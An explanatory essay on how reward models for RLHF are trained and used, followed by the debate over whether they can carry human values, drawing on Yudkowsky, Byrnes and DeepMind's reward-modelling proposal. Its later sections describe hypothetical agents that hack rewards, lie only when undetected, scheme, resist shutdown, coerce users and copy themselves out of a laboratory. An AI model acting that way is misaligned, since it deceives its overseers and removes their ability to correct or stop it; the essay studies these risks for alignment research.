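# Can learned reward models carry human values?

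## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a piece of behaviour, usually a question and its answer, and outputs a single number. Developers train the network on human judgements so that answers people liked get higher numbers than answers they did not. They then use the numbers to train a second AI system, such as a chatbot. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

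In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, a reward function (any rule that assigns a number) scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as something that chooses actions or answers. The reward function for a board game is easy to write, since it can give one point for a win and none for a loss.

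### Why anyone learns a reward

Most of what people want from a machine has no ready-made score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula would often reward behaviour the programmer didn't want. Yet anyone can look at the pan and tell whether the eggs came out right. People can demonstrate some tasks instead, but they cannot easily control a robot with many joints and a non-human shape, even though they can recognise when it moves well.

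Language poses the same problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem with no built-in score. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the consequence is a longer text. Qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness are hard to turn into a score.

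Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score themselves. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people about less than 1% of what the system did, trained a network to predict their judgements, and let the network score everything else. They showed people pairs of video clips a second or two long and asked which was better, because they had found that people compare things much more consistently than they grade them. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips, even though no one had a formula for a backflip.

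### The procedure, step by step

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method at OpenAI to GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of internet text. They hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, and assembled roughly 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. Ordinary training on these demonstrations produced a starting model that already responded in roughly the right way.

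Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine machine-written answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this was a cheap way to get many pairs. Most comparisons were judged by only one labeller, also because of cost.

The researchers built the reward model from a language model that had been through the demonstration stage. They replaced its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number. A reward model built this way starts with what the original network learned from its training text.

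Reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts, with the reward model fully replacing the human labellers. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the policy's probabilities towards answers that scored well.

Developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the new policy's answers and refitting the reward model. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected feedback only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies.

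The labellers preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time when the models were the same size. They also preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### From comparisons to scores

Labellers supply choices, and the reward model has to supply numbers. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into ratings:

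P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as the gap between the scores grows. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

The reward model's error on each pair of answers, called the loss, is −ln P(the answer the labeller chose beats the other one). Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The gap of 1.0 means the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is about 73%. The loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31, if the labeller chose A, and −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, if the labeller chose B. A model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair. Training adjusts the model's weights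 to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the strongest adjustments coming from the pairs it predicted worst.

The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of zero has no natural meaning. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also gives each answer one score for everybody. If half the labellers strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the best fit gives A and B equal scores, just as it would if all the labellers were indifferent.

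Labellers also sometimes make mistakes, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability that they prefer either option at 95%.

### Training the policy against the scores

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy's objective has two parts. Leaving aside an optional extra term that Ouyang and colleagues used to preserve GPT-3's older skills, training maximises the average of

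r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is a prompt, y is the answer the policy wrote, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave to it. The reward term pulls the policy towards answers with high scores. The other term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the policy for making an answer more likely than the starting model did, and β sets the price. With β at 0.1, making an answer ten times as likely costs 0.1 × ln(10), or 0.23 points of reward.

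The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If two answers are equally likely under the starting model and the reward model scores them one point apart, then with β at 0.5 this policy makes the higher-scoring answer about 7.4 times as likely as the other. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest score, however strange it is.

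The penalty exists because the reward model was trained mostly on answers from the starting model and its near relatives. Its scores are less reliable for answers unlike those, which are called out of distribution. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a Chinese language model, reports that its developers dropped the KL penalty when training on reasoning tasks, to speed up improvement.

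Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method captures preference relationships equivalent to those a reward model captures from the same data.

PPO also uses a value function, or critic, which newcomers easily confuse with the reward model. The reward model determines what counts as success, while the value function estimates how much reward the policy will collect. The algorithm compares that estimate with the actual reward to work out whether an answer turned out better or worse than expected. "Value" here means expected reward and has no moral sense. Ouyang and colleagues started their value function from a copy of the reward model's weights, but the two networks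 still had different jobs. Training can also work without a critic, though it still needs a source of reward. GLM-5's developers sampled 32 answers to each reasoning problem and compared each answer's reward with the average of its group.

### Values, preferences, scores and goals

RLHF involves human values, the preferences people state, the scores a reward model gives and the goals of the trained policy. Each of these can differ from the next, but people easily confuse them when discussing RLHF.

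Human values are what people care about, including things they have never put into words and things they disagree about. Stated preferences are the choices that particular people made on a particular task. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a specific group, not to any broader notion of human values. Their labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They worked for pay, followed OpenAI's instructions, and judged prompts from OpenAI's customers without seeing where the answers would end up. The instructions alone could make the labellers' choices differ from what the researchers themselves valued. The reward model was trained on comparisons in which labellers put helpfulness to the user first, although the researchers cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness and asked labellers to put those first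 in the final evaluation.

A reward model is a network whose scores predict which answers human labellers will prefer. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the labellers' choices correctly predicted 72.4% of those labellers' choices and 69.6% of the other labellers' choices. These results are respectable because they are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, but they cover only the kind of answers the labellers were already seeing.

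The policy's goals, if it can be said to have any, are a separate question, because the policy is a different network from the reward model and receives no score once training stops. Training may have left it with a disposition to do what the labellers wanted, a disposition to do whatever scores well, or a set of habits that worked on the training prompts. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system learns a goal that fits the reward during training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere.

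A sensible instruction to labellers may have led InstructGPT to hedge in ways nobody wanted. The researchers told labellers to reward epistemic humility. They suspected that labellers then tended to favour answers that hedged, and that the reward model picked up the pattern. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately.

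### The rewards in use today

By 2026, a reward model trained on human comparisons was one of several sources of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides these sources into trained reward models, rule-based rewards and language models acting as judges.

A rule-based reward comes from a fixed check. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a short program looks for the final answer in the required format and tests whether it matches. For a coding task, the program runs the code against tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that such a check has no learned parameters and gives the same result every time. However, it works only where there is an unambiguous right answer, and it is only as reliable as its rule.

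A rubric judge is a language model that marks an answer against written criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the judge passes or fails the answer on each criterion and the reward is the fraction passed, so an answer that meets six of eight criteria earns 0.75. Low cost is part of the appeal. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a small model on prompts with an average of 7.44 criteria each, and the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps.

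Of these rewards, a preference-trained scorer is plainly learned. A rule-based reward is not, because a person wrote it, and if it contains a mistake, another person can find it by reading the code. A rubric judge is partly learned. Its criteria are written in plain language, but a neural network decides whether an answer meets them, so worries about how neural networks generalise apply to the judge even if the rubric is perfect. A reward labelled "verifiable" can also depend on a learned model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists science and mathematics under verifiable rewards, but reports using a model to check the answers because it beat a plain matching program by 2.0% on average.

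Laboratories combine these sources of reward. GLM-5's developers used rules, outcome reward models and language-model judges together in their general training stage. They describe rules as precise but narrow. They consider outcome reward models, which give a whole answer one score, steady and efficient but more open to reward hacking, where a policy earns high reward in a way its designers did not want. They describe language-model judges as harder to exploit but noisier. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check and replaced the conventional reward model with a rubric-guided judge for the rest. That judge is the policy itself, which DeepSeek trains by reinforcement learning to evaluate answers as well as write them, using a small set of human annotations. The reward for these tasks is therefore still learned,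 but it does not come from a separate model.

Human comparisons are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's paid workers, and describes the later stages of training as aiming for behaviour that fits the values in a written constitution. Rules can supply the reward for much of mathematics and programming, but tact, honesty and harm have no answer key, so the reward for these still depends on a network's learned judgement.

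Critics argue that a reward model will fail to carry human values because, like all neural networks, it generalises unpredictably, and because nobody can properly check what it has learned. Some of their opponents think reward learning can be made to work. Others hold that a reward model can train a system to behave well without containing human values at all.

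## The argument that learned reward models are doomed

The case against learned reward models has five premises:

1. A reward model is itself a neural network, so learning the reward moves the problem of unpredictable generalisation into a second network and does not remove it.
2. A capable policy produces situations unlike the reward model's training data.
3. Training a policy for high scores seeks out the reward model's errors.
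4. Nobody can read off from a network what it rewards, so its errors surface late.
5. Human judgements contain systematic errors, which a faithful learner copies.

Different authors supply different premises, and none sets out the whole argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2006 that a learned measure of human happiness would fail outside its training data, and that people would notice only when it was too late. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that people's feedback contains systematic errors and that nobody knows what goes on inside large networks. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, argued in 2025 that such agents would find and exploit the errors in a trained reward model.

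Byrnes nearly connects the worry about generalisation to the worry about opacity. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that a powerful agent would exploit a trained reward model, then writes that a good reward function would look like legible program code, "not like an inscrutable trained classifier". *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introductory essay on AI alignment, connects the two worries more explicitly, but it discusses an agent's value function rather than the reward model.

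### The smiling faces

Early on, Yudkowsky criticised a 2001 proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they had learned as the values of more intelligent machines. As in RLHF, one learned system supplies the score and another learns to raise it. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligent machine would satisfy such a recogniser by filling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

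Hibbard answered that anyone able to build such a machine could also build a better-than-human recogniser that would not mistake a molecular picture for a smile. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky replied with a story that he said might not be true. Researchers train a network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classifies another 100 photographs perfectly, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

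The extra 100 photographs could not expose the mistake because they came from the same collection. Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models on new labellers, but this test had the same limit because those labellers judged the same kinds of answers.

Labelled examples alone cannot determine what a network learns. There are 16 possible black-and-white images of four pixels, and 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. After someone labels ten of the images, 64 sortings still agree with every label and differ only on the other six images. Yudkowsky did the calculation for images 256 pixels on a side, which have 2^65,536 possible forms and 2^(2^65,536) possible sortings. Any realistic set of labels leaves an astronomical number of sortings that fit it perfectly. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to learn some patterns rather than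 others. The calculation proves that good labels do not guarantee the right rule, but it does not show how often real networks learn a wrong one.

In an email to Hibbard in June 2006, Yudkowsky explained why the mistake would surface late. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular faces, so nobody can label one as a non-smile. Once it can make them, people's frowns are outweighed by an enormous number of faces that the recogniser scores as happy. Yudkowsky attributed the delay to the machine's limited powers during training, and did not argue that people would be unable to inspect the recogniser.

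Hibbard objected, in his *Reply to AIRisk*, that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with feed-forward neural networks, one kind of algorithm. Today's developers cannot use that defence, because their reward models are neural networks. Hibbard had also revised his plan in 2004 so that the machine would keep updating its idea of happiness according to whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky expected such a machine to mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

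He thought that even a perfect smile detector would fail. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a strong one could fix their faces into permanent smiles. The detector would still generalise exactly as its designers hoped, so the failure would come from their choice to measure smiles.

### How a policy finds the errors

A policy changes in response to the reward model's scores, so the reward model has to work on inputs that its own mistakes helped to produce. The tank detector did not have this problem, because the Pentagon's photographs stayed the same whatever it output.

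Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers can train only on behaviour that is safe to try, so they have to hope that good behaviour carries over from weak systems to dangerous ones. A more intelligent system also has new options, including ways to deceive its operators, so problems can appear that no earlier test could have revealed.

Byrnes adds that unfamiliar behaviour is much of what people want from an advanced agent. An agent that invents things will come up with plans nobody has thought of, and a reward model cannot have been trained on examples of those. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he considers penalizing the agent for straying out of distribution, roughly as the KL penalty does for chatbots. He expects that a penalty large enough to protect the reward model would also stop the agent from having new ideas.

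Optimisation can turn a very rare error into the usual result. Suppose a reward model gives every answer the same, correct score, except for one bad answer that it scores 10 points too high. The starting model would write this answer once in a million attempts, so someone who checked 1,000 random answers would almost certainly miss it. In the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty, the bad answer's share is about one in 6,700 when β, the weight of the penalty, is 2. Lowering β to 0.5 strengthens the optimisation and raises that share to 99.8%, even though the reward model is unchanged.

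The example assumes that training reaches the best possible policy. In practice, the algorithm can reinforce only what the policy tries, so training may never find an answer that rare. The danger also depends on what behaviour the error rewards. Byrnes describes a language model that, under strong optimisation against its reward model, ends up printing "bean bean bean". He regards this as harmless because the optimisation has made the model less capable. He worries instead about a future agent that is good at long-term planning, which would pursue an equally odd target competently.

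### Opaque networks and mistaken judges

If people could look inside a network and list everything it rewards, they could correct the mistakes before training a policy. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can do this for large networks. Researchers can graph which words a model attends to, but the graphs don't show whether the model is planning to kill its operators. He adds that people cannot judge an advanced system by its output either, because the output has to pass through a complicated world before its consequences appear.

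Yudkowsky made these points about the advanced agent, so applying them to a reward model requires further argument. Developers can run a reward model on any example they like, and they have no obvious reason to expect a deceptive score. But they have to think of the example first, and the tank story shows how easily people can overlook a whole category of examples. Opacity is therefore most harmful where the policy explores behaviour that its developers have not imagined.

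The premise about human judgement differs from the others because it describes a fault that better learning makes worse. Random mistakes, like those Christiano and colleagues allowed for, average out as the data grow, but Yudkowsky is concerned about regular, predictable ones. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores the wrong answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher, and a million more comparisons will only make that figure more precise.

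*What Values May an AI Learn?* considers how this could affect the honesty of a chatbot whose value function learns to predict human approval from the system's internal states. Users mostly approve of true statements, so the value function might learn to favour whatever the system believes. But users sometimes approve of falsehoods they don't detect and reject truths they don't believe, so favouring what the user believes predicts approval better. It is also about as simple to learn, because a system that predicts users' replies already tracks their beliefs. Training would therefore tend to replace honesty with telling people what they think is true. The same reasoning applies to a reward model, which also learns by predicting people's judgements, although the essay gives no experimental evidence that this happens.

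Yudkowsky extends the point to people who come under pressure from the system they are judging. An agent can raise its score by doing good work, but also by deceiving the people who assign the score or taking control of the scoring. He therefore denies that human approval is a reliable ground truth about whether an action was good, however well a network learns to predict that approval.

### Punishing lies and punishing detection

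Byrnes's main argument concerns what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. A standard reward model is behaviourist because it scores an answer without using information about how the policy arrived at it. A program that checks whether code passes its tests is also behaviourist, so the argument would apply even if the reward function contained no neural network.

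Suppose an agent's overseers want it to be honest, so they give it a negative reward whenever they catch it lying. They cannot penalise lies they don't notice, so, as Byrnes points out, a negative reward for lying is in practice a negative reward for getting caught. Because some lies go unpunished and benefit the agent, training consistently supports the rule "don't lie unless you can get away with it", but not the rule "don't lie". Byrnes argues that, over time, the agent ends up with the motivation that training consistently supports.

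A made-up example shows why heavier punishment doesn't help. Suppose the overseers detect 95% of lies, and an agent loses 10 points for each detected lie and gains 1 for each undetected one. An agent that lies at every opportunity loses 9.45 points on average, so it soon learns to stop. But an agent that can tell which 5% of lies the overseers will miss, and tells only those, averages 0.05 points more per opportunity than an honest agent. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points makes such an agent more cautious but gives it no reason to prefer honesty.

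Byrnes expects the habit to start small. An agent might leave out something barely worth mentioning, then write something hard to follow, and later hide what it had done. Flattery could turn into manipulation by similarly small steps. Eventually the agent would be scheming, which Byrnes defines as pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do something extremely harmful. His main example is an agent in a laboratory that would like to send a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power, which would help it get reward for almost any task.

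Developers could set traps by offering the agent fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes doubts this would change what the agent wants. A prisoner whom the guards have punished for several escape attempts will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the front door is open. The punishments taught him which attempts would fail, and Byrnes expects traps to teach an agent the same thing. He still recommends them as a check.

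Another hope is that training will settle on "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning already handles such exceptions. For example, a Pac-Man agent can learn that touching ghosts is bad except when they turn blue. Simplicity might decide between two rules that predicted reward equally well, but in his scenario the agent has seen undetected rule-breaking lead to reward, so the rule with the exception predicts reward better.

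He acknowledges that the basic argument isn't conclusive. Escaping the laboratory might be an excellent way to get reward, but reinforcement learning doesn't always find excellent strategies, especially in an environment as complicated as the real world. The argument is strongest for an agent that has already succeeded many times by breaking rules undetected, and can recognise what those successes have in common.

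### The fitness coach

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes applied his objections to a plan by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton had predicted in a book chapter that future agents would become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. They proposed drawing the agents' rewards from things people can measure in the world, such as profits, exam results and energy consumption. To let users steer an agent, they suggested a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and produces a single reward.

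In their example, a user asks an agent to improve the user's fitness. The network turns this into a reward based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user can later report whether they are satisfied, and this feedback adjusts how the network combines the measurements. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from the measurements. Silver said in a podcast that such a system could change course when people showed distress, but he added that making it safe would need much more research.

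Byrnes asks how an agent could maximise its reward if it were powerful enough to do anything. It could force the user to exercise endlessly by threatening to kill them, and prevent them from switching it off. If the reward depended on steps counted by a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depended on hours of sleep, the agent could drug the user. An agent rewarded for a user's results in a Spanish exam five years away could copy itself, steal money to hire tutors, and bribe or threaten the examiner.

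Byrnes argues that user feedback does not solve the problem, because the agent can influence the feedback too. An agent rewarded for positive feedback can force people to give it, and one rewarded for signs of happiness can alter people so that they show more of them. Byrnes interprets the proposal as a system that learns how to weight, say, 100 measurements. He calls the range of possible weights a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination gives a powerful agent a dangerous incentive, learning to choose among them does not help.

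In the comments below his post, Byrnes says that the exercise example does not depend on poor generalisation. The agent's reward is high while it holds the user prisoner, and if the reward were low, the agent would learn from that and let the user go. More generally, he says, agents that keep learning as they act correct their mistaken expectations about reward, because each new action soon becomes part of their experience. He makes two exceptions. Some actions are irreversible, such as an agent permanently editing its own reward function. Agents may also avoid an experience on purpose, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to start craving it.

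This reply settles the matter for a reward computed from heart rate, sleep and steps, but not for every reward that fits Silver and Sutton's description. A network that takes in everything that happens between agent and user could, in principle, detect that the user is a prisoner and give a low score. Whether it would do so reliably depends on how the reward model generalises, even if the agent's own generalisation doesn't matter. Byrnes admits that he may have misread the proposal. He also says that putting a learning algorithm inside the reward function changes the form of the exploitation without ending it. To support that claim for a network with such broad inputs, he needs the earlier argument that a policy will find a trained network's errors.

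### When developers can no longer correct the agent

Reinforcement learning often goes wrong today, and researchers usually fix the problem. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result, and train it again. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop. For example, one agent learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles while on fire. The researchers could respond by adding rewards for passing points along the course, or by removing the targets the boat kept hitting. Byrnes expects this loop to keep working for some time.

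Byrnes expects it to fail once agents become good enough at planning. A skilled planner prepares for obstacles, like someone who packs a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. If an agent has a goal its developers would object to, their power to switch it off or retrain it is also an obstacle. Its best plan may be to behave well while they are watching, and to gather resources and copy itself elsewhere until they can no longer stop it. The developers would see nothing to fix. Clumsy attempts at deception might give earlier warning, but he expects companies to train these away and conclude that they have solved the problem.

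Until then, agents like this could be very profitable. In the comments, Byrnes imagines an owner who tells an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after confirming that the money is real and the methods were acceptable. The owner doesn't need to specify good business practice in advance. This works as long as the agent can't seize the button or coerce the person who holds it. Byrnes doesn't think it would work for AI safety research, because the agent would learn to produce whatever persuaded the person with the button, and people in that field have long been persuaded by incompatible arguments.

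### Rewards that look at reasoning

Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, and he looks for it in the human brain. People often behave decently when nobody can catch them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he imagines an all-powerful being that offers to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in return for a cup of bubble tea. Most people would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant. In his account, the brain's reward system responds to what a person is thinking as well as to what happens.

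He suggests a mechanism for this. The brain learns to recognise other people when they are physically present, using built-in cues such as faces and voices. When nobody is there, the learned recogniser stops updating but still responds to thoughts, so harming absent people without consequences doesn't teach the brain to stop caring about them. An AI equivalent would use techniques for interpreting neural networks to compute part of the reward from the agent's internal reasoning. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives curiosity as an existing example of a reward that depends on an agent's internal state, since it rewards the agent for encountering something new to it.

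Looking at internal states is not enough by itself. Byrnes believes that curiosity makes an agent harder to align, and says he does not know how to write a reward function that produces compassion. A commenter on his post about scheming objected that an agent could also learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, and Byrnes partly agreed. Yudkowsky had already argued that training an agent against a detector of bad thoughts partly removes the thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. If the detector is itself a trained network, all the worries about a reward model's generalisation apply to it too.

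### Today's chatbots and tomorrow's agents

Byrnes does not think RLHF has turned today's chatbots into schemers. Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which they learn to continue text written mostly by people. People who write kindly are usually not hiding a murderous plan, and a model that imitates them learns the same pattern. RLHF then makes some of the model's existing behaviour somewhat more likely, and the KL penalty keeps the model from changing much. Byrnes thinks a kind answer from such a model is reasonable, though limited, evidence that it hides no malice.

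Byrnes's argument is about agents whose competence comes mostly from reinforcement learning. Such an agent has not learned to imitate human behaviour, so its reward has to shape everything it does. Weak optimisation protects a chatbot from the flaws in its reward model, but Byrnes believes it would leave this kind of agent unable to do anything impressive. He has in mind a design that nobody has invented, which would learn and plan as the human brain does.

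Byrnes also thinks language models could come to resemble these agents. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards any method that succeeds, and he cites reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more often than their predecessors. As developers do more of this training, the human patterns from pretraining may matter less. He presents this as a possible trend, and his 2025 estimate that pretraining accounted for 99% of a language model's competence was a rough guess.

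### From imperfect to doomed

The premises about neural networks and human judges show that a reward model will be imperfect. People still use exam marks and company profits, which are also imperfect measures, so imperfection alone is no reason to give up on reward models.

The premises about unfamiliar situations and optimisation support a stronger conclusion, that a reward model's errors matter more than its average accuracy suggests, because training pushes the policy towards them. How much more they matter depends on how hard developers train the policy, how capable it is and what kinds of errors it can reach. The argument doesn't establish any of these, so it cannot show that a particular reward model will fail badly in a particular use.

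Developers can notice bad results even when a reward model is too opaque for them to rule out errors beforehand. Anyone could see that Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent was playing endless rallies, and collecting comparisons throughout training avoided the problem. As long as people can recognise a failure and recover from it, the argument's premises describe a difficult engineering task that takes repeated attempts.

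The conclusion that reward models are doomed depends on the assumption that an error will eventually cause irreversible harm before anyone finds it. Yudkowsky makes this assumption openly. He says that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try" with a system able to kill everyone. He does not claim that any of the difficulties would defeat human science if researchers had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He also does not require an AI to capture human values perfectly, and would accept one that performed some enormously useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

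Byrnes uses "doomed" for a narrower claim about motives. He argues that behaviourist rewards will produce agents that would escape if they were confident of succeeding, but leaves open whether they will ever get the chance. He compares them to a child who enjoys climbing trees and sincerely says he wants to go to outer space, but is easy to stop. The conclusion that a bad motive will lead to catastrophe also depends on assuming that the agent can defeat the people and machines guarding it. One commenter thought that even the claim about motives should be "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed".

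Yudkowsky and Byrnes also disagree about how closely an agent's goals will follow its reward. Yudkowsky compares training to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing and produced people who use contraception. He expects training to leave an agent with goals that differ from the reward, even if the reward is exact. In that case, perfecting the reward model would not be enough to make the agent safe. Byrnes is more worried that an agent's motives will fit the reward too well, including its mistakes. If so, the quality of the reward function matters a great deal, and an agent that stopped adjusting its motives to the reward at the right moment might be safer than one that continued.

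A defender of reward learning can therefore accept that every reward model contains errors and still reject the conclusion that learned reward models are doomed. They might argue that training rarely reaches the catastrophic errors, that an agent can learn good motives from a flawed reward, or that people can correct the failures that matter before the harm becomes permanent.

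## The argument that reward learning can work

Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the most detailed case for reward learning in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They asked how to build agents that behave as their users intend. They considered one agent serving one user, and left open whose preferences an agent should follow when people disagree. They thought complete trust in an AI system was impossible and unnecessary, and aimed for enough trust to say confidently that new systems were better aligned than existing ones. They also warned that their approach might not work, and listed many ways it could fail.

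### Separating the goal from the skill

Under the DeepMind proposal, a reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and a policy learns by reinforcement learning how to achieve it. The user doesn't have to comment on every action or know how to do the task. They judge the results, and the algorithm works out which actions led to them. Developers can also examine the two networks separately to check whether an agent misbehaved because the reward model scored the bad behaviour highly or because the policy failed to learn what the reward model rewarded.

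The separation also allows solutions that nobody would have demonstrated. In one game against a human Go champion, DeepMind's AlphaGo program played a 37th move that no person would have recommended, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. The same freedom lets an agent exploit a bug in a simulator, so the reward model has to distinguish brilliant surprises from unwanted ones.

Leike and colleagues rest the plan on two assumptions. The first is that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people manage to learn what others want, and networks have learned other concepts nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. A peer reviewer, for example, can assess a paper they could not have written. The researchers admit this fails for a yes-or-no question,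 where judging the answer is as hard as giving it, but they expect judging to be easier again if the user also asks for an explanation.

They also offer a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. The proof starts with the set of all possible histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, and assumes this set isn't empty. The agent is then rewarded every few steps if, and only if, its history so far belongs to the set. Any policy that maximises this reward behaves acceptably. Byrnes's objection about undetected lies wouldn't apply to such a reward function, because it would detect every lie.

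The proof shows that a suitable reward function exists, which critics rarely dispute. Yudkowsky's calculation about smiling faces concerned the chance of finding the right function among all those that fit the labels. Leike and colleagues accept that a real network must be able to represent the function, learn it from a practical amount of data and generalise correctly. They treat whether it can do each of these as an open research question.

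### The weaknesses its authors expected

The first difficulty is the cost of feedback. Leike and colleagues estimated that people could annotate all the full-length films in a large online database, about 500,000 hours of video, for roughly $50 million. But more data would not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Many networks extrapolate linearly far from their training examples, so the predicted reward can grow without limit as an input becomes more extreme.

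The researchers said the greatest weakness of their approach may be that an agent can exploit the reward model's errors. They pointed to a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which a new agent trained on Atari video games against a reward model that no longer received feedback. The reward model's scores rose while the agent's real game score fell sharply. Even with a perfect reward model, the policy could fail to learn the behaviour the model rewards.

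One remedy is to keep collecting feedback while the agent trains, as Christiano and colleagues did, so that the user can penalize each loophole the agent finds. This corrects mistakes only after they happen, which is too late if the first one is unacceptable. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest asking users about imagined situations, perhaps described in words, and building agents that check their plans against the reward model before acting. An agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward model also has no incentive to tamper with that model, though it can still exploit the model's existing mistakes.

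To find those mistakes, adversarial training uses a second agent to search for behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. A person reviews what the agent finds, and the corrected examples go into the training data. The researchers warn that this could require more feedback than is practical to collect.

A reward model could also provide an estimate of its uncertainty. One way to get this is to train several reward models and compare their scores. Suppose three models give a familiar plan scores of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and give a strange plan scores of 7.0, 1.0 and −0.5. The strange plan has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but a cautious agent that uses the lowest score would choose the familiar one, or ask a person. This method fails when all the models have learned the same mistake. Several networks trained on the tank photographs in Yudkowsky's story could all have learned to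 recognise the weather rather than the tanks, and their matching outputs would not have revealed the error.

Leike and colleagues suggest blocking outright the actions that lead to the worst outcomes. A penalty of 100 points will not stop an agent from taking a forbidden action that it expects to earn 1,000 points later, but a block works however large the reward is. Someone still has to identify which actions lead to disaster, or train a model to identify them.

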